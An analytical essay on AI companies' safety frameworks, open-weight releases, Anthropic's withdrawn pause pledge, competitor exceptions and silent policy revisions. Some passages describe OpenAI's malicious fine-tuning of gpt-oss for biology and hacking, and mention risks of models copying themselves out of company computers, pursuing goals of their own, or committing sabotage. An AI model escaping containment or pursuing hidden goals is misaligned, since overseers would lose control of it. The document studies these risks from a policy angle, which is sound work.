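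Meta's business was changing too. In the 2024 letter, Zuckerberg had said that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away did not hurt its revenue. *Life After Llama*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that with Muse Spark, Meta was preparing to compete for business customers against OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A company that sells access to a model loses some of those sales when anyone can download it.

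In August 2026, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would resume some open-weight releases now that "Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running," as quoted in Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. This reason concerned neither safety nor money, and it suggests the pause was partly organizational, since Meta had rebuilt its AI division after Llama 4. He published Muse Glimmer the same day and promised the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in the coming weeks".

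Meta released them nine weeks later as Muse Spark Open. It said in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it had given the model additional safety training because of the risks of open weights, and that the model had met the thresholds for release in the company's framework. It published detailed results in a model card and promised a full evaluation report "soon".

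Extra training is a reasonable precaution against casual misuse, but it does little to stop someone willing to fine-tune it away. It matters more how dangerous the model was before Meta added any safeguards. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, adopted in April, Meta can deploy a high-risk model once safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate. The release is fairly well justified if Muse Spark Open was moderate-risk to begin with, but if it needed safeguards to reach that level, the release depends on protections that users can remove. Meta did not say in its announcement which was the case. A full report published after the weights can inform later release decisions, but Meta cannot undo this release in response to it.

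Meta also withheld the weights of some models. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta would not say whether it would open Muse Spark 1.3. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reported that Meta wanted to keep the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary, and that Alexandr Wang, its AI chief, cited security and performance in explaining the company's approach.

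Safety seems unlikely to be the main reason for this sequence. Meta withheld Muse Spark in April and published a later, presumably stronger version in October. Meta has not argued that the risk of publishing fell in between, although it might have, because of the added training or because rivals had released comparable weights. The reasons Meta gave for the return were about its organization and its wish to spread AI widely. A safety explanation fits Wonder better because it is the more capable model, but Meta also has the most commercial reason to withhold it.

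### OpenAI tests its own condition

In March 2025, OpenAI announced that it would publish the weights of a language model for the first time since GPT-2. It then postponed the release twice. In June, Altman attributed the delay to something unexpected and amazing the research team had done, not to safety. On July 11, days before the new release date, he postponed it again for further safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, explaining that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back."

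OpenAI may also have wanted to keep its long-awaited model from looking weak beside Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on the same day as the second delay. An outsider could not have told from the announcement alone which reason mattered more.

OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, in two sizes on August 5, about three weeks late. An accompanying paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), describes how the company had tried to make the model dangerous.

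The researchers called their method malicious fine-tuning. They trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a skilled attacker might, instead of testing it as users would receive it. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a threat and trained the model on them with web browsing and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding. For cybersecurity, they trained it in a coding environment on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a test system to find a hidden piece of text.

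Wallace and colleagues then compared the results with two baselines. The first was OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework in both areas. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3, so by OpenAI's reasoning it was also below "High". Against the second baseline, other open-weight models, they found that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available to the public but did not substantially advance the frontier. They wrote that these results contributed to the decision to release the model.

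Using both comparisons is better than using either alone. The comparison with open models measures marginal risk, and the "High" threshold prevents many small increases from adding up to a dangerous level, as long as OpenAI does not move it. In July, OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT agent, a more capable product, as "High" in biology as a precaution. By the same standard, a somewhat stronger open model might well have been treated as "High" too.

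The study's argument from o3 holds only if OpenAI classified o3 correctly. Training methods also improve, so an attacker in 2027 may be able to make gpt-oss more capable than OpenAI's researchers could in 2025. Because OpenAI ran the tests, set the threshold and made the decision, its staff had an interest in a particular answer, although outside experts reviewed the method before the release.

Still, this is one of the better uses of a safety qualifier by any AI company. OpenAI had described the threshold beforehand, tested for the danger specific to open weights, and published its method and a slightly unfavorable result. Anyone with enough computing power can download gpt-oss and try to prove the company wrong. Outsiders can't do that with a withheld model, which is a reason to ask for more evidence from a company that withholds weights than from one that releases them and publishes its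 tests.

The episode does not show what OpenAI would have done if the model had failed. A three-week delay is a small sacrifice. Giving the model away was a larger one, since OpenAI said that the larger version performed close to o4-mini, which it was then selling. However, the company kept its best models closed.

### xAI's older models

In March 2024, Elon Musk said that xAI would open-source its chatbot model Grok within the week, and the company published the weights of Grok-1 six days later. At the launch of Grok 3 in February 2025, he said xAI would open-source each version once the next was fully out. He said Grok 2 would follow when Grok 3 was mature, probably within a few months.

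The release took six months. On August 23, 2025, Musk announced that the weights of Grok 2.5, xAI's best model of the previous year, were available under a license that restricts their use in training other models. He said Grok 3 would follow in about six months, around February 2026.

The rule contains no safety qualifier. It takes effect when the next model is mature, and xAI decides when that is, so the company can delay without citing danger. Waiting for a successor makes the rule fairly safe in one way, because a model that is a generation old usually adds little to what other open models can do. But if one generation of Grok were the first to give novices serious help with a biological weapon, it would still be dangerous after its successor appeared, and xAI would have to break its promise or publish the model. A well-written safety exception would let xAI withhold the model without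 breaking its promise.

### Do warnings protect incumbents?

Many supporters of open weights suspect that warnings about them serve the companies that sell closed models. Those companies gain customers if free alternatives disappear, and they can afford to comply with safety rules that would be too expensive for a small laboratory. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have also lobbied Washington over large-scale distillation. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and open developers can use it to catch up.

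A further objection is that withholding weights creates another danger by concentrating power. In *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), Zuckerberg argues against responding to the dangers of AI with "an extreme concentration of power". He told Axios that centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks others were discussing (*Zuckerberg*, 2026). On this view, a company that withholds weights for safety reduces one risk but increases another, and a calculation of marginal risk should include both.

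Some critics accept this argument but don't trust Meta. In *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026), Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Zuckerberg was right about the importance of open-source AI. Lane said people need it to defend systems such as voting and public benefits against AI hackers, but he thought only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's models. The full headline of Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) adds that he is the last person to trust to deliver it.

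A company can profit from a warning that is true, which weakens both the suspicion about incumbents and the charge that OpenAI used safety as a pretext. Companies can also have commercial reasons to release weights. When Meta did not sell access to models, giving weights away cost it little and hurt rivals that did sell access. Self-interest is therefore about as much reason to doubt Meta's enthusiasm as OpenAI's caution.

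The more substantial reply is about the risks of publishing weights. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that for some future models these risks could be extreme enough to outweigh the benefits, and that developers could pursue many of the same benefits in other ways, such as sharing models with selected researchers. These alternatives answer the complaint about research better than the one about power, since the company still chooses who gets access.

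Whether a company should withhold a model's weights depends largely on whether defenders would gain as much from them as attackers. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that well-equipped institutions can check bad actors. This is plausible for software, where a defender with more computing power can find and fix more flaws. It is much weaker for biology, because even a government with a thousand times more computing power than a terrorist still has to manufacture a vaccine and administer it. So a company could sensibly publish a model that is good at hacking, after giving defenders a head start, and refuse to publish one that is equally good at designing pathogens.

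The head start may be short. Anthropic says a Chinese model nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws eight months after Anthropic first had models of that class.

Supporters of open weights can argue that an American company that withholds its weights mostly hands the market to Chinese developers. They are probably right about models well behind the frontier, because equivalent weights are already available. But withholding the weights of a frontier model can still give defenders some months to prepare.

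## Promises to stop, and the exception for competitors

A company can withhold a model's weights and still earn money from the model, but if it stops training or releasing new models, rivals may overtake it. In 2023, Anthropic made the best-known promise to stop. It largely withdrew the promise in February 2026 because of what it expected rivals to do. OpenAI once promised to stop competing with a rival that was careful, but it has since reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival is careless.

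### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter levels for more capable models. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, the central promise was that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

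Anthropic retained this promise through several revisions. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. If the safeguards were late, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If it could not do so, it would have to withdraw the model or pause training.

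Anthropic's policy included an exception for competitors from the start, in a footnote. Williams and Freund quote the 2023 version, which let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The footnote's example was a malicious developer moving so recklessly that a global catastrophe was close, in a situation where AI could help to prevent it. In October 2024, Anthropic broadened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if a rival had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. If Anthropic lowered them, it would also invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation.

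The 2024 exception could apply whenever a less careful rival caught up, which is fairly common in this industry, whereas the 2023 exception would almost never have applied. Anthropic's changelog for October 2024, reprinted in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), describes eleven notable changes but does not mention the broader exception. That makes it a silent revision, unless one thinks the change was too small to matter.

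Many people took the promise to be firmer than it was. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led that year's rewrite of the policy, points out that Anthropic had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. But he admits that it had been "easy to get the impression" that the company was binding itself. Anthropic's staff seem to have encouraged that impression. In the comments on Karnofsky's piece, a critic recalled that employees had described the policy as an explicit commitment in almost every conversation on the subject, and had invited the critic to hold the company to it.

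In the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic says that its previous policy had required acceptable risk levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This is hard to reconcile with the footnote, and it makes it understandable that outsiders had read the old promise the same way.

### What Version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separated the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what other companies do from those it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic promised to maintain its existing ASL-3 protections, such as filters on dangerous questions and controls against theft, for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Most of the stricter safeguards became recommendations.

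The difference between Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for all developers is clearest for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic plans to log and analyze all critical development work, start ambitious security projects, test its models' alignment systematically and report what it finds. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that using or stealing the model would not make anyone, including a leading state or the company's own staff, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Meeting that recommendation would probably require SL4, a security standard from the RAND think tank meant to resist theft by state-level attackers.

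Anthropic could complete all the work it plans without reaching the result it recommends for developers. The old policy would then have required it to pause or invoke the footnote. Version 3.0 allows it to continue but requires it to explain in a published risk report why the benefits justify the risks.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, it said its tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Even an extensive laboratory trial was inconclusive, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models appear before they end. Second, it said that governments had moved slowly and that the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, it said that one company might be unable to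 build the strictest safeguards alone. RAND calls SL5, the standard above SL4, "currently not possible".

The difficulty of building the strictest safeguards is a better explanation for Anthropic dropping the pledge than the ambiguity of the tests. By its own account, Anthropic had responded to ambiguous results by applying the stricter safeguards anyway, and it could have continued to do so. But if the strictest safeguards are impossible to build, a promise to pause until they are ready is a promise to stop indefinitely. Many of the people who praised the policy in 2023 would have said they liked it for that reason.

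Anthropic says it could have kept the pledge and defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to comply easily, but decided against this because doing so would have undermined the spirit of the policy. That decision deserves some credit, since a loose definition would have been much harder for outsiders to notice than a dropped promise.

The timing is less flattering to Anthropic, which relaxed a requirement as it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had triggered it. The old policy had a threshold called AI R&D-4, for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Once a model crossed it, the company had to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) wrote in an update log that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that confidently ruling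 this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, Version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one and changed the affirmative case from a requirement to a recommendation.

Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered some of the same issues, and said openly that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. The timing therefore doesn't prove bad faith, but Anthropic gave up the promise at about the time when keeping it would have begun to be burdensome.

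### Appendix A

Anthropic replaced the pledge with three promises in an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". Each depends on what Anthropic believes about other companies.

| Scenario | What Anthropic must believe | What it then promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a "highly capable" model or will imminently develop one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
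| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it does |
| General upleveling | There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

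The promise to stop while in the lead applies when stopping is easiest, because a developer that is far ahead can wait without losing its position. Anthropic may also resume as soon as the lead shrinks. The promise still has some value, because a company in front will be tempted to use its lead to get further ahead. But "clear evidence" about competitors will be hard to find when laboratories keep their strongest models private. Anthropic admits that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies.

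Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors applies only if all competitors close to a highly capable model are careful. If four of five such competitors have excellent safeguards but the fifth does not, the promise does not bind Anthropic.

Although it is not a promise to stop, the upleveling promise is the one most likely to matter in ordinary times, because one competitor with one better safeguard is enough to trigger it. Williams and Freund welcome it and encourage other companies to copy it.

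Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all within months of a highly capable model, and one of the rivals is careless. Appendix A does not require Anthropic to delay, however dangerous its own model is, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not all of its competitors have strong safeguards. This situation is plausible in the next few years, and it is the one in which a pledge to pause would have mattered most.

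Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were careless. Now it starts from weaker ones and has to strengthen them only if it has a clear lead or its rivals are careful. If Anthropic does not know what its rivals are doing, Appendix A lets it go ahead, whereas the old policy required it to keep its safeguards.

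Readers complained about some of the wording, and in April Anthropic added a passage to the appendix in Version 3.1. It said the company would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases that the three scenarios do not cover. Anthropic explained in its update log that it remained free to pause whenever it deemed this appropriate, as it had been under Version 3.0. This was surely true, because any company can pause without a policy that permits it. The passage allows for voluntary halts such as the one that Eadicicco (2026) reported on November 30 in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, but it obliges Anthropic only to consider them.

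The newest version, 3.4, is dated July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. It keeps the same three scenarios but changes the definition of "highly capable". In Version 3.0, a model was highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The definition in Version 3.4 is met only if Anthropic concludes either that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI progress has dramatically accelerated.

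The acceleration test is hard to meet. Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and also twice as fast as they ever did over an extended period without it. If a normal year multiplies "effective" computing power by 9, a doubled pace would multiply it by about 81. Automation must also plausibly be a substantial cause, and further acceleration must seem likely. Steady progress would not meet the test, even if progress would have slowed without AI tools. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and has been hard to define.

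Anthropic has now declared this threshold met. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) quotes a securities filing of November 10 in which the company based this finding on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". A day earlier, the company had said, while expressing uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already called it plausible that Anthropic crossed the threshold by mid-July. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the company's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required 2.

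If the expected models are imminent, half of the condition for a company in the lead now seems to hold. The other half requires Anthropic to have clear evidence that OpenAI, Google and all other competitors will not soon reach the same point, and the company has not claimed to have any. It said in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Under Appendix A's wording, Anthropic could meet the threshold and still have no duty to delay.

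### OpenAI's clause and its counterparts

OpenAI added a competitor clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

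These conditions are better than the ones in Appendix A in at least two ways. A rival's release is public, so outsiders can check part of the trigger. OpenAI also has to confirm what a rival has done before relaxing its safeguards, so they stay in place if it is unsure.

The condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds, because it depends on a judgment about how much risk OpenAI would add. Once a careless company has released a dangerous system, almost anything OpenAI does will add little to the total. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival also demands little if the rival has hardly any safeguards. It should at least stop two companies with the same clause from repeatedly relaxing their safeguards in response to each other. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards but kept them better than its rival's, the rival could not use OpenAI as an excuse to relax further. Both companies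 could still justify relaxing their safeguards by citing a third that had made no promises.

Google DeepMind wrote a broader exception into its framework in February 2025. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole, and said that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it did not attach a list of conditions. This was a precedent for Anthropic's distinction between plans and recommendations, though a much less conspicuous one.

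Meta's definition of its thresholds has a similar effect. Its first framework, also from February 2025, based them on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario. If a rival's model already enables the same scenario, Meta's model does not reach the threshold, so Meta does not need to invoke or announce an exception. xAI's numerical limits do not refer to competitors.

All five companies also signed the Seoul commitments of 2024, in which they promised to stop if a model's risks stay above their thresholds, with no exception for competitors. A company that went ahead because of a careless rival would have to argue that its own model was still below the threshold. It could probably do so, since each company writes its own thresholds, but the argument would be about the model's danger and not about what rivals were doing.

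### The promise to stop and assist

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI gave competition as a reason to stop. The company worried that the last stage of work on AGI could become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

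OpenAI has never declared this condition met. Nobody can measure a rival's chance of building AGI, so the example trigger is less precise than it looks. The Charter does not specify who decides whether the condition is met, so the decision falls to OpenAI. It could conclude that the condition was not met because the rival's values were wrong, its safety work was poor, or OpenAI was just as close to AGI itself.

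The last loophole is probably the most important: the clause applies only if somebody else is ahead. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have models near the frontier, and Anthropic expects its own research to accelerate dramatically. This looks much like the late-stage race that OpenAI feared in 2018. But when several companies are about equally advanced, each can say that nobody is ahead, and the promise never takes effect.

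The promise has also become much harder to keep, because OpenAI now has a large business to protect and investors who expect a profit. A company in that position would be reluctant to announce that a competitor deserved to win, and its investors would be even more reluctant.

OpenAI did not repeat the promise to stop and assist in *Our principles*. Its 2025 restructuring agreement with California's attorney general preserves the promise, at least formally, by requiring OpenAI to keep publishing the Charter as a statement of the principles it will use. OpenAI could satisfy a narrow reading of this requirement by leaving the page online. A more natural reading is that OpenAI should also be able to explain how it would recognize the moment to stop competing, which it has not done.

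### Would a lone pause make the world less safe?

The exceptions at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind rest on similar reasoning about competition. One Anthropic executive put it bluntly. In a remark to TIME quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's fuller argument has three premises:

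1. If a careful company pauses alone, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.
2. The world will then be less safe than if the careful company had continued.
3. A company should not promise to do something that would make the world less safe.

It follows that a promise to pause should depend on what rivals do.

The premise about who sets the pace is true only if rivals are close behind and less careful. Anthropic wrote in Version 3.0, and repeated in Version 3.4, that this situation "has not yet arisen" but seemed likely enough to prepare for. The effect of a pause also depends on how long it lasts and what it covers. A company that delays a release for two months while continuing its research may lose some customers, but it will still be at the frontier when it returns. Investors do not always react badly to a pause, either. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits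 pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose after its November announcement.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), partly because he thinks a different group of rivals, authoritarian states, must not build powerful AI first. But he also argues that developers need to slow down. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI companies closely, agrees with him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the US has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions. If so, competition with China is a reason to avoid a very long pause, but not a short one.

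The existence of a careless rival doesn't by itself show that a lone pause makes the world less safe. A careful company that continues adds the risk of its own models and may push its rivals to go faster, but it may also make them safer through its research, example and influence on the law. Continuing is safer only if that benefit is larger than the two added risks combined.

Suppose the rivals alone would create a 5% chance of catastrophe. The careful company's models add 1 percentage point, the extra racing adds half a point, and its good influence removes 2 points. The total is 4.5% if it continues and 5% if it pauses, so Anthropic's premise holds. Now suppose its next model is more dangerous and adds 3 points instead of 1. The total is then 6.5% if it continues, so a lone pause makes the world safer even though the rivals carry on.

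Anthropic's old pledge applied only when a model was dangerous and its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic's own contribution to the risk is largest in those cases, so the premise is most likely to be false then. The premise is much more convincing as a reason for Anthropic to exist and compete than as a reason to release a particular model that it cannot make safe.

People disagree most about Anthropic's influence on others. Amodei calls this influence a "Race to the Top". When job candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Anthropic also points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that such frameworks later informed laws in California, New York and the EU. This influence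 is real, though some of it came from the pledge that Anthropic has since dropped.

Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is racing toward superintelligence to lead on safety, and that this draws others into both the race to superintelligence and the race on safety. He thinks this is not worthwhile if even Anthropic's standards are inadequate, as he believes they are. Amodei partly agrees. He writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and that a company that isn't the leader can still pull others upward, though less powerfully. A company that paused and fell to second or third place would therefore keep some of its good influence while adding less to the race.

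Williams and Freund think that if Anthropic had paused because it could not control the risk, people would have taken the pause as a credible signal of danger, and governments might have acted in response. A risk report that calls the danger unacceptable and then justifies going ahead is unlikely to have the same effect. They add that they had never thought a pause was very likely.

The third premise, about what a company should promise, faces an older objection. People make binding promises because they expect to want to break them later. A pledge to pause has no effect while safeguards are keeping up, so it could matter only when pausing would set the company back and rivals were close. If competitive pressure is a good enough reason for Anthropic to withdraw its pledge, then the pledge never gave anyone much protection.

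The best reply is that a promise nobody will keep does not protect anyone either. Williams and Freund compare three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the pledge and actually paused, which by its own reasoning would have left it behind. It could have kept the pledge and used the footnote when the time came, which would have given it an incentive to argue that it was adding little to the risk. Or it could drop the pledge openly and publish more about its risks, as it did. Williams and Freund prefer this last option, though they began with a rather negative view of the rewrite and became more positive as they studied it. They also note that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it had such serious consequences.

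This reply is fairly strong, and it also counts in Anthropic's favor that it changed the policy before the feared situation arose. Dropping the pledge on the day a dangerous model was ready would have been much worse. But the timing also weakens the case for the change, because in February 2026 Anthropic could not point to a case where pausing alone had gone badly, or even to a time when the old policy had required a pause. It gave up the pledge because of how it expected its rivals to behave, and those rivals are also trying to predict what Anthropic will do.

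This creates a further difficulty because every company can cite the others. Suppose three laboratories all promise to match their competitors' safeguards once those competitors are careful. If none is careful, none has broken its word, and each can truthfully say it is waiting for the other two. The same promises would keep all three careful if they started out that way. So promises like the one in Appendix A can help preserve good behavior, but they do not give anyone a reason to go first. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will treat Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more in exchange.

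A law that applied to everyone would solve this problem. Williams and Freund argue that if collective action is the real difficulty, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation, and in March 2026 they thought it was doing less than its own reasoning implied. Amodei has since proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI self-improvement and a way to control the pace of frontier development. Mowshowitz supports much of this, but in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) he judged a leaked Anthropic draft bill not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. In his November essay, Amodei said that federal rules should mostly be a floor that states could exceed.

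Amodei also made a new promise of sorts in that essay. He believes that AI can be built safely, and he added in parentheses that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He did not mention competitors. If he meant it literally, he would pause alone at some level of danger, even if that left careless developers in the lead, so he does not fully accept the conclusion of the competition argument. The promise would take effect only if Anthropic's leaders changed their beliefs, which nobody outside the company could verify.

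Accepting all three premises does not require accepting Appendix A. The premises support an exception for cases in which a lone pause would do harm, such as OpenAI's clause or the 2024 footnote. Under either, the company keeps its safeguards until it has found that a rival is careless. Anthropic could have kept its pledge, moved the exception out of the footnote, and added OpenAI's requirement to announce any use of it. That would have addressed the concern about reckless rivals while still requiring Anthropic to pause whenever it could not show that the concern applied.

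## How the policies are rewritten

Anthropic replaced the policy that contained its pledge to pause, so it never had to break the pledge. Every company in METR's comparison has reserved a similar power to change its framework. OpenAI and Anthropic call their frameworks living documents, and Google DeepMind (2024) described its first one as "exploratory" and expected it "to evolve significantly".

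Such a clause gives a company more freedom than a safety qualifier does. To invoke a qualifier, the company has to make a claim about a particular case, such as that a model is dangerous, and outsiders can dispute it. The company can rewrite the rule without having to claim anything about any model, and the new rule also covers every later case.

The main check on the power to rewrite these policies is procedural. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body. Anthropic must also publish the new text before it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog.

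### Why the first rules needed changing

Some early rules were guesses. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024, Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint that would only prompt more testing. It said it had originally wanted "to establish some threshold" while it learned more about the threats.

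Numerical thresholds could also rest on guesses. Anthropic later set one at two years' worth of AI progress in a single year. It estimated that "effective" computing power normally grew 35-fold a year, the product of 4.2 for more computing power, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements made after training. The 3 was an "informal estimate". If the true figure was 2, effective computing power normally grew about 24-fold a year, and the threshold should have been an increase of about 550 times instead of more than 1,200.

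Other rules turned out to be impractical and were hardly worth keeping. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some of its tests had not been designed to establish the required safety margin, which allowed for a sixfold increase in scale. It said nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence.

A company often discovers the flaws in a rule when the rule starts to get in its way. If it relaxes every requirement it misses, it will always appear to comply, even when its reasons are plausible. In the same review, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it then extended the deadline to six months. Its reason was plausible, since the short schedule had pushed its staff to test often instead of improving the tests.

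A rewrite can also remove parts of a policy that nobody had complained about. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the 2024 version, points out that the old policy covered "containment", which includes preventing a model from copying itself out of the company's computers, while the new one covered only security against theft. According to the critique, the old policy had not done much about containment at the level of safeguards then in preparation. Still, Anthropic did not list the removal among the notable changes in its changelog.

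### Counting silent revisions

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how often companies leave such changes out. Zhu collected the published frameworks of twelve developers and any explanations the companies had written for their revisions. Seven developers had published more than one version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from these developers and traced 710 commitments, including newly added ones.

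Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, strength or consequence, who had to act, or what the company would disclose. For each one, Zhu asked whether a reader of only the company's own account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. Three changes illustrate the possible answers.

| Company | Earlier commitment | Later commitment | The company's account | Zhu's code |
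|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Not to release a high-risk model | To deploy one only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower | The measure changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" | Announced |
| Microsoft | To discuss improving the framework every six months | To do so at least every twelve months | "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" | Partially announced |
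| OpenAI | To keep enabling outside research and government access | To use outside evaluators at its own discretion | No mention | Silent |

Unlike the lenient measure, the strict measure counts partially announced changes as silent. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so the rates cover the other eight pairs, which contain 392 material changes. Of these, 252 (64%) were silent by the strict measure and 118 (30%) by the lenient one. The difference is made up of changes like Microsoft's, which a company mentioned without telling readers what it had done.

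Anthropic's account of Version 3.0 runs to more than 14,000 words, mostly because it explains why the company loosened its commitments, but by the strict measure 58 of the 86 material changes were still silent. For example, Anthropic did not mention that it had dropped a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. The list had one entry, cyber operations, for which Anthropic had said it would consider releasing models in phases. Six weeks after dropping the list, it withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking abilities and gave it to defenders first. Anthropic evidently still did what it had promised, although by then nobody could have held it to the commitment.

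A redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, shows changes more reliably than a written summary. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions, but not for Version 3.0, the largest revision. Zhu found that the redline for Version 3.1 marked all five material changes, while the two written summaries published with it did not disclose two of them by the strict measure.

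Companies also sometimes replace a policy file without changing its version number. Zhu found nine such replacements, most of them trivial, such as a corrected surname. But in March 2025, Meta deleted the words "match or" from its framework's description of the models it covers. The framework then applied only to models that exceed the frontier, although the Seoul commitments, which Meta had signed, also cover models that match it.

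Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. By the strict measure, companies made 70% of weakenings silently, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Google DeepMind fully announced none of the 23 weakenings that Zhu found in its two most recent revisions.

However, in DeepMind's latest revision, from April 2026, ten of the sixteen changes to existing commitments strengthened them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, judged the update an improvement overall.

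### How far to trust the figures

The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If all of them count as strengthenings, weakenings make up only 48% of all material changes. Counting them all this way is probably too generous, because a company can add a trivial promise while dropping an important one. Neither figure weights changes by importance, so Anthropic's pledge to pause counts the same as Microsoft's twice-yearly discussion.

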